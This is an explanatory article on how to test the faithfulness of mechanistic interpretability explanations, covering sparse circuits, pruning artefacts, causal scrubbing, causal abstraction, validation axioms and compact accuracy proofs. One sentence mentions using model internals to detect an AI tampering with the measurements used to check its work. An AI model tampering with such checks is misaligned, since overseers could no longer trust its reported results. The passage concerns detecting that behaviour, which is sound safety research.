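The researchers started with a dense model and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over roughly the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections. Sparsity during training seems to be essential for smaller circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) instead removed weights from image models after training, and the models' circuits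 grew slightly larger on average.

The OpenAI team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. To find a circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that connect the layers. An automatic procedure then learned which nodes to switch off, balancing the loss on the task against the number of nodes left. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation over the whole training distribution. This is a somewhat harder test than the 2022 one, which preserved grammatical information because its averages came from sentences with the same grammar as the task.

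The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The pruned circuits were sufficient for the task, since they did it with everything else ablated, and necessary, since ablating only the circuit badly damaged the full model's performance.

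One of the simpler tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The diagram of this circuit shows all 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
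3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

Of the 41 connections between the four main parts of this circuit and the rest of the network, 32 play no part in this task. The description also simplifies slightly by treating the signal the head uses to search for the mark as a constant. Fixing that signal across all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The researchers call the first increase small, but it is about 18% of the second.

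A circuit for counting nested brackets provided a better test because researchers could use it to predict a failure. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

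The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but one the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. After pruning, the team rescales the model's final scores to restore its calibration, but isn't sure this is justified.

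The circuits also fail full causal scrubbing, which requires performance to hold when every unimportant node takes any of its normal values. The researchers found this much harder to achieve than preserving performance under mean ablation, which sets each of these nodes to its average. They argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing activations into unusual states should hurt performance far more often than it helps.

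### Interpretable yet unfaithful

Jacob Drori tested that assumption in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories, reproduced the main finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and looked for signs that pruning had created a mechanism the model didn't use.

In the first test, Drori pruned for a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods,", the circuit had to output "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. A good language model wouldn't do this, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that were right more than 95% of the time. Choosing "she" or "he" correctly took about 10 nodes. So finding a small circuit that performs a task well doesn't prove that the model performs the task that way, or at all.

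Other pruned circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head finds the name in the sentence and takes information from it. In the pruned circuit, the same head took information equally from every word, and still succeeded because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything but names. In another case, a node detected questions in a pruned circuit but not in the original model.

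Finally, Drori tested the pruned circuits on new inputs. The pruning used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always have different genders. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. The second rule fails when both people have the same gender, and the full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been using that rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that got almost all of those sentences wrong. The runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data.

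Drori's pruning used zero ablation, while OpenAI's used mean ablation. Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. The results therefore show that this kind of pruning can produce mechanisms that the unpruned model doesn't use, but not that OpenAI's published circuits have this flaw. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit also has evidence that Drori's circuits lack, since OpenAI used it to predict correctly how the unpruned model would fail. Drori also stresses that the problem comes from the pruning, not from sparse training.

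Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, may be part of the explanation. Pruning removes most of what contributes to the activations, and the rescaling then magnifies what is left. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But this didn't reliably make them more faithful. They handled same-gender sentences better in one model and worse in another.

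Commenters on the post mostly accepted the evidence. One was surprised about zero ablation because their team had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Another objected, by analogy, that finding a usable screw among randomly shaped pieces of metal doesn't mean that looking at a screw reveals nothing about its purpose. That is fair, but the question here is whether the full model ever uses the circuit that was found.

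The most constructive reply came from a researcher who works on splitting up a network's weights. If two parts outside a circuit have large effects that cancel, ablating both changes nothing and the circuit looks sufficient, but ablating only one would reveal the problem. The researcher therefore suggested letting an adversary choose which outside parts to ablate to maximize the loss. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Bushnaq and colleagues found this kind of test important for identifying which pieces of their model mattered, and say this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding circuits.

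### Replacing activations with predictions from a description

Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes a test that is stricter in another way, because it tests the written explanation itself. Researchers first write a description of when each feature is active. They then predict the feature's activations from the description alone, replace the real activations with the predictions, and run the rest of the network. If performance does not drop, the descriptions contain everything about those features that the network's performance depends on.

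Passing the replacement test is much harder than scoring well on correlation. For the invented month neuron, the predictions had a correlation of 0.875 with the real activations, even though they were 10 where the real value was 6 and 0 where it was 3. The correlation would be the same if every prediction were 100 times larger. The replacement test would feed those wrong numbers to the next layer. When the test covers many features at once, errors in early layers also distort the inputs to later layers.

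OpenAI ran a simpler, related experiment on its sparse circuits. The researchers allowed each node only two values, "on" and "off", and retuned those values to keep the loss low. This often worked, though the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two values, such as a node that distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The experiment tests whether a node's exact activation matters, but not whether a written description of the node is correct, because the network's own activations still determine whether the node is on or off.

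Gao writes that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest available metrics, but this is hard to interpret because the essay doesn't list those metrics or define the scale. On the usual scale, a zero would mean that the explanation does no better than ablating the parts it describes. The claim can't apply to causal scrubbing in every setting, because Redwood used it on a small network and got scores of 72% to 88%. Gao concludes that the field should reward rigour more, since few people want to publish a stricter test that makes their results look no better than older ones.

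Low scores helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, doubts that anyone has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Shlegeris would instead judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to check its work.

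## Formal correspondence between explanation and network

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the network still performs well. A more demanding test swaps activations that the explanation treats as different and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This second test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a common language for most of the field's methods.

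### Matching variables to activations

In causal abstraction, the explanation is an algorithm with named variables. Researchers align it with a network by giving each variable its own group of activations and a rule that translates those activations into a value of the variable. Groups can't overlap, and the alignment ignores any activation outside them. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change to its group of activations.

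The hand-built network with ten weights finds the smaller of two numbers by comparing P′ with Q′. A simple explanation has one variable, "which number is smaller", and outputs its value. To align this explanation with the network, we ignore the earlier activations P and Q, treat P′ and Q′ as one group, and keep only which of them is larger. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines these three operations: ignoring activations, merging them into groups, and merging the values that a group can take. If we give the network 3 and 5 but replace P′ and Q′ with their values for 5 and 3, it outputs the second position, as the explanation predicts.

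This explanation passes every such test but gives very little information, because a variable for the answer placed just before the output would pass in any network that answers correctly. As with causal scrubbing, a vague hypothesis is barely tested. If an algorithm has no variables between input and output, we can test only whether its outputs match the network's.

### A network that adds three numbers

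*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activation at L. Then we run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activation at L with the saved one. This swap is called an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the intermediate sum from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

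Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = swaps after which both give the same output / all swaps tested

If the two inputs in each swap are identical, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the ordinary agreement rate. The table shows the test applied to three networks that all add perfectly.

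| What L holds | How the network gets its output | Output after the swap (prediction: 12) | IIA over all pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | Adds z to L | 12 | 100% |
| x + y | Adds x, y and z elsewhere and never uses L | 6 | 6.7% |
| y + z | Adds x to L | 12 | 6.7% |

The network that never uses L comes from the appendix of the 2021 paper. A classifier trained to read x + y from L would succeed every time, so being able to read a value from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The swap doesn't change this network's output, so the output matches the algorithm's only when x + y is the same for both inputs.

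The last network shows why a single swap isn't enough. It adds y and z first, so the hypothesis is false, but the swap still gives 1 + 11 = 12. This happens whenever x − z is the same for both inputs. Over all pairs of inputs, the false hypothesis is easy to spot because the network has 28 possible outputs. In a network with only yes-or-no outputs, a false explanation could score about 50% by chance.

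The same paper also tested BERT, an early language model, on judging how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm works out the relation between matching phrases and combines the results step by step. BERT was right about 88% of the time. The researchers took 1,000 examples that it got right, tried swaps between all pairs, and looked for the largest set within which every swap worked. They found a sizeable set for almost every variable in the algorithm, but much smaller sets for a network that was right only 46% of the time.

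This is good evidence that BERT computes some of these relations, but it falls well short of a full interpretation. The researchers chose each set of examples because the swaps worked on it, so the explanation doesn't cover a distribution specified in advance. They also tested each variable separately instead of the whole algorithm at once.

Partial success of this kind is normal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes work on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. To score an approximate match, researchers must decide how to measure the difference between two outcomes, which interventions to sample, and whether to report the average, as IIA does, or the worst case.

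### Variables spread over several neurons

A variable doesn't always have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that checks whether two bits, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we guess that h₁ represents p. We start with p = 0 and q = 1, and replace h₁ with its value for p = q = 1. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers no. The algorithm predicts yes, because p is now 1.

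The algorithm is right even though the guess was wrong. The two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap p, and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs yes. Distributed alignment search, the method proposed in the paper, finds such rotations automatically by adjusting a rotation until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

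The rotation is an example of a matching function, which converts activations into new coordinates and gives each variable its own set. Researchers could use a more complicated function than a rotation, and how much a high IIA means depends on which function they use.

### Four checks on each step

IIA compares final outputs, so it doesn't directly check whether the explanation's intermediate values agree with the network's. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four checks, which they call axioms, that cover both outputs and intermediate values. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of consecutive steps. For each step, the researcher must supply two functions. "Read" translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and "write" translates the explanation's values back into activations.

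In the table, "before" and "after" are the network's activations before and after a given step, and f is the explanation's version of that step. The value v is the result of running the explanation by itself from the original input through that step.

| Axiom | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | read(after) = v | An explanation that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate values |
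| Component equivalence | read(after) = f(read(before)) | A wrong account of this particular step |
| Prefix replaceability | The output stays the same if write(v) replaces "after" | Intermediate values that leave out something the rest of the network needs |
| Component replaceability | The output stays the same if write(f(read(before))) replaces "after" | An account of this particular step that leaves out something the rest of the network needs |

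Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a stated input distribution, where ε is the error rate the researcher will accept. Researchers test each condition on a sample of inputs, which don't need labels, and count the failures.

The adding network that never uses L shows why both kinds of condition are necessary. The explanation "compute x + y, then add z" passes the equivalence checks because x + y is stored at L. But if the write function puts x + y at L and leaves every other activation at its average, the network outputs 13.5 for every input and fails the replaceability checks. The explanation could pass with a write function that adds z itself and puts the total where the network uses it, but that function would then be doing computation that the network is supposed to do.

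### How errors build up

Small errors can accumulate across the steps of an explanation, so checking each step separately may not be enough. If each step is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, an explanation with k steps could give the wrong value on up to k × ε of inputs. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent, all 100 steps would be right on only about 37% of inputs.

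For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound only by assuming that every step of the network is reversible and that the write function exactly undoes the read function. Real networks rarely meet these conditions. The prefix checks avoid the problem by running the explanation from the start, so its early errors carry over into later steps.

### The 2-SAT transformer

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that solves 2-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

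(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

Each pair of brackets is a clause. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Here, setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false is enough. The formulas in the study had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The two-layer transformer was right on 99.76% of the test formulas.

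The researchers' explanation has three steps:

1. The first layer turns the text into a list of clauses. At the second term of each clause, the layer's attention goes mainly to that term and the one before it.
2. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons test the formula against particular assignments. One of them, for example, tends to be active if the formula is true when x₀ is true and the other variables are false.
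3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active.

The network tries the assignments by brute force. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the second step. One uses simple rules, which list one to three assignments for each neuron and predict that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that keep a neuron inactive. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the simple rules and the second for the trees.

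| Check | List of clauses | 34 neurons | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.43% / 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.43% / 0.43% |

The simple rules are better at predicting the network's answers but much worse at predicting its neurons, so a test that compared only outputs would favour them. Only the equivalence checks reveal their errors on the neurons. The neuron measure is a little strict, because it counts a formula as an error if any of the 34 predictions is wrong. If the neurons' errors were independent, an 18.2% error rate would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron.

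The list of clauses leaves something out. Writing the list back into the network meant using a standard set of activations for each clause and average activations everywhere else. This changed the network's answer on up to 4.2% of formulas, even though the clauses were right every time.

Some of the results depend on choices that the axioms leave open. The near-perfect score for clauses treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as equal. If the order has to match, the error rate is 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, since it makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer. (Continuous values also need a rule for when two of them count as equal, which came up when the researchers applied the axioms to a network that does modular addition.)

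More worryingly, the read function counts a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but the write function sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the neurons' activations changed the answer on 13.5% of formulas with the simple rules and on 24.9% with the trees. This is probably because the real network sometimes adds up moderate activity from several neurons, so the rule that any active neuron is enough doesn't quite describe how it decides.

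Palumbo and colleagues also tested how errors build up by replacing 1% of the clauses in the explanation's list with random ones. With ten clauses per formula, this put a mistake in about 9.5% of the lists. The results of the component checks on the later steps did not change. The error rate in the prefix check on the final answer, using the trees, rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, so only the prefix checks detected the effect of the bad clauses on later steps. Most of the mistakes still disappeared before the final answer, since one wrong clause often doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable. Adding up the errors of the separate steps would therefore have greatly overstated the explanation's error.

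The axioms don't set a maximum for ε. If the limit were 5% at every step, this explanation would fail because of its neurons, although its final answers are almost always right. Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and they describe two stricter conditions as goals for future work. The first requires that the explanation can be compiled into a network with the same architecture, and the second that the compiled network also has the same weights. An explanation that met the second condition would account for every parameter, but a trained network's weights contain a lot of accidental detail that no readable program would reproduce.

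### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfect IIA score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique. Suppose a network stores 1/x where the explanation has x. Swapping one always swaps the other, so IIA is the same for both descriptions. According to Palumbo and colleagues, their axioms don't distinguish the two either unless the read and write functions are restricted, for example to linear ones. We could treat these two descriptions as nearly the same, but other cases are harder to dismiss.

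In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. They searched in two ways for explanations built from logic gates such as "and" and "or".

In one search that started with circuits, researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way to label the neurons with logic gates so that the labels fit the activations and each label followed from the labels of the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 labelings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

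The other search started with algorithms. XOR can be written as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Méloux and colleagues tried to align both with the network and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They had counted 56 different formulas of limited depth for XOR, so testing two covered only a small part of the possible search.

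One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron holds a + b, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. It computes "or" if we count it as "on" above 0.5, but "and" if we set the threshold at 1.5. Each label captures part of what the neuron represents. With only four different inputs, apart from some random noise, many labels fit the data, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each neuron.

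Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks to test whether the problem persisted, and found that it was worse in larger ones. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

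Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity. The number stopped falling at about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

The numbers for circuits probably overstate the problem. To count as a circuit, a subnetwork only had to compute the right answer by itself, and the full network may never use it that way, as with Drori's pruned circuits. Many of the 85 circuits might fail a completeness test. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they passed swap tests inside the full network.

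### When the matching function does the work

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the matching function can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given some fairly mild assumptions:

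- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough activations, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Such a match means little, as a hypothetical network shows. It reads the digits x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, stores them as the single number 123, and later outputs the sum of the stored digits. We claim that it stores x + y. Our matching function computes x + y = 3 and z = 3 from 123 and treats them as two separate variables. We then replace the value of x + y with 9, taken from the input 4, 5, 6. To convert 9 and 3 back into an activation, the matching function returns a number whose digits add up to 12, such as 453. The network outputs 12, as we predicted. The swap succeeded because the matching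 function did the addition, while the stored number contained only the original digits.

The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained matching functions of different kinds and compared them. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the next was a rotation, and the most flexible was a small reversible neural network.

The first test used a network that takes two pairs of items and answers yes if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The proposed explanation was that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With a rotation, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network has mostly stopped using these variables by then. With the flexible function, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested this. The flexible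 function also scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Their explanation had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible matching function, IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It was also high on fully trained models that were too small to have learned the task. Researchers train the matching function to make the outputs correct after swaps, so a flexible one can learn the task even if the network has not.

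The problem became visible when the test sentences used names that were not in the matching function's training data, because IIA was then low. The function had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable in the model. Testing on new sentences with names from the training data did not reveal this.

### Restricting the matching function

The most common response is to allow only linear matching functions, such as rotations. This rules out the trick with the digits of 123, and it fits the widespread assumption that networks store features as directions in the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction for features that researchers have reason to think are linear. In their largest language model, the score for linear functions rose during training roughly as the model's performance improved, while a flexible function scored almost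 perfectly from the start.

But there is strong evidence that some networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear test would miss those. A linear matching function can also still help, since linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model itself. And restricting the function doesn't make the explanation unique. The networks that compute XOR had many perfect alignments even though the researchers matched variables directly to neurons.

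Under this approach, a claim of completeness is conditional. Someone could say that an explanation is complete if the network stores all its variables linearly, but they would need separate evidence that it does. At a minimum, the same procedure should fail on an untrained network and succeed on kinds of input that weren't used to fit the matching function.

### Preferring simpler explanations

Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. This works only if we count the matching function as part of the explanation. "It stores x + y" is short, but in the example with 123, the matching function does most of the computation.

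It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler function. Researchers had the same debate about probes, the classifiers they train to read concepts from activations. Some wanted to check how easily a probe could memorise random labels. Others wanted to plot its accuracy against its complexity, or to measure minimum description length. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never settled and now applies to causal abstraction too.

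Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments either. The two algorithms for XOR have the same number of gates if we don't count negations, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. In the 2-SAT study, the simpler rules did better on one test and worse on another, so the choice between simpler and more complex rules depended on what the researchers wanted to explain.

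A claim based on simplicity must also remain provisional, because we usually can't show that the shortest explanation found so far is the shortest possible. A network may have learned a needlessly complicated method, in which case the simplest explanation that passes the tests would be wrong.

### Accepting several explanations

The third response is that we shouldn't expect only one. Two explanations can differ because they describe the same network in different amounts of detail. Suppose a network computes XOR with two neurons,

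h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

and outputs 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. We can say that h₁ represents "at least one bit is 1", that h₂ represents "both bits are 1", and that the network outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. We can also say that h₁ counts the ones and h₂ holds the excess above one. Both explanations pass every possible swap. They don't conflict, because ignoring the difference between a count of 1 and a count of 2 turns the detailed explanation into the coarse one.

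The three operations of causal abstraction produce coarser explanations from detailed ones, and each explanation can be exactly right at its own level. Anyone who claims that an explanation is complete therefore has to specify the level. For example, an account of which logic gates the network uses could be complete even if nobody can explain the exact activations, or the loss that depends on them.

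This doesn't resolve every conflict. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level, and "(a or b) and not (a and b)" isn't a coarser version of "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The researchers suggest that people who only want to predict and control a network might accept both explanations. Physicists similarly accept two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

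That seems fine for many practical purposes, but it changes what an explanation means. If two algorithms both pass, each correctly predicts the effects of swapping its own groups of activations, but neither result shows that the network uses only that algorithm. This is partly because an alignment can ignore most of the network, and the ignored activations could implement a different algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and give causal evidence for leaving any part out. This might not reduce the number of explanations to one, but it would stop researchers from calling an explanation complete when another algorithm fits the parts they ignored.

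## Proving the network's accuracy from the explanation

An explanation can pass every swap test even if it leaves out most of the network, but a proof that the network is accurate has to account for anything the omitted parts might do.

For the hand-built network with ten weights, such a proof takes two lines. The scores for the two positions are b − a and a − b. The first is higher exactly when a is smaller than b, so the network is right on every pair of different numbers. Someone who understands the network can therefore prove its accuracy without checking every pair one at a time, which would be impossible.

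In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, called the bound. A good explanation should yield a short proof. Each proof combines a program that calculates the bound from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with the same design. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and its tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

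They compare a proof to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to whatever value does the most damage, instead of to zero or an average. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a low bound, never to a false one. (The proofs do treat computer arithmetic as exact, and the researchers left rounding errors to future work.)

### Transformers that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP layers and 8,320 parameters. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

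The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 12, 47, 3 and 50, the head gives 50 about 41 times as much attention as 47, so 50 gets nearly 98% of the total. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

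### From 17 million inputs to 179,000 cases

The longest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. The shortest proof takes one line and also requires no understanding, but it shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

The researchers call the proof between these "cubic" because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It sorts inputs by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the first three numbers are "fillers", meaning smaller than the largest. In the input 50, 31, 12, 7, the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and the fillers are 31 and 12. The proof then takes three steps.

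1. **Make the fillers identical.** The proof checks 50, 31, 31, 7 and 50, 12, 12, 7 instead of the original input. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so the lead of any wrong answer on the original input lies between its leads on these two. If the network gets both right, it must get the original right too.
2. **Assume the worst order.** The proof lets the effects of position do as much harm as they can, so one case covers every order of the first three numbers. This costs little because those effects are tiny.
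3. **Count the inputs covered.** With 50 as the largest number, 7 as the last and two fillers, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 inputs but only 50 cases, one for each filler from 0 to 49. Suppose the network passes with every filler except 48 and 49. It must then be right on 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the inputs. The proof counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may get most of them right.

The first step depends on the actual attention weights. If the proof used only the fact that the output is an average, it would have to allow for a head that gives no weight to the largest number, and the accuracy bound would be 0%.

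Over all the groups, this leaves 178,816 cases. The program also calculates the attention and copying scores once and reuses them, which brings the total down to about 34 million operations, about 4 million times fewer than checking every input would take. The average accuracy bound is 95.3%, which leaves about 790,000 inputs unproven, though a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

The proof saves more computation as the input gets longer. Gross and colleagues tested 604 more networks, some of which take as many as 20 numbers as input. Checking every input of that length would take roughly a billion trillion times the computing power used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The researchers estimated from samples that the true accuracy was 99.5%.

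### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive one, the cubic one and 100 shorter ones. The shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They treat all fillers well below the largest number as one group and assume the worst case for that group, because they can't check every combination of largest number, last number and filler. Some also replace the attention scores with a simple pattern plus a limit on the error. The table gives averages for the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained values rounded to powers of two.

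| Proof | Operations | Unexplained values | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group the small fillers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| Also use a cheaper limit on the error | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The researchers measure understanding by counting "unexplained values", the numbers that a proof has to get from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them. The exhaustive proof needs 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers, while the cubic proof mostly needs the entries of three 64-by-64 tables.

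Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained values tend to be shorter, and concluded that short proofs seem to both require and provide understanding. The claim that they require understanding is partly true by construction, since looking up more values takes more operations. The pattern also comes mainly from the large gaps between the exhaustive proof, the cubic proof and the rest. Among the shorter proofs in the table, simplifying the attention scores halves the unexplained values but doubles the operations. As for providing understanding, the researchers could read some facts about the networks from the proofs, such as that the direct path hardly depends on the last number, but they report no qualitatively new insights.

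There is better evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for those that the simple attention pattern fit more closely. For one type of proof, the closeness of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

Across all the strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding of the network have looser bounds, because they compress the network more and lose more detail. A grade for an explanation therefore has to combine the tightness of the bound with the length of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs on this basis as a way to evaluate explanations found by any other method. But nobody has said how tight the bound and how short the proof must be before a network counts as fully explained.

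### How small errors grow

The attention scores show why the shortest proofs do so badly. Each network calculates these scores by multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues subtracted the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like random noise. The proof has to show that this noise can't make the head attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one.

In the network they studied most closely, the attention score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, and the noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. So the noise is harmless. But to find the figure of 1.85, the program has to multiply out the noise matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Cheaper methods have to assume that the errors in the four matrices combine in the worst possible way:

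| How the program limits the noise | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply the largest amounts by which each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound the matrices one after another, without multiplying any | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

A limit of 43 allows for enough noise to outweigh a difference of six between two numbers, and a limit of 2,732 allows for enough to overwhelm the attention pattern completely. Raising the limit from 5.7 to 97 lowered this network's guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 29%.

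Real errors often cancel, but a proof can use this only if it shows why. Suppose one quantity is either 10 or −10 and a second is always its opposite. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for −20. Gross and colleagues tightened such bounds by moving the variation that two terms share into one of them before taking the worst case. Without this step, the average bound in the third row of the earlier table falls from 70% to 35%.

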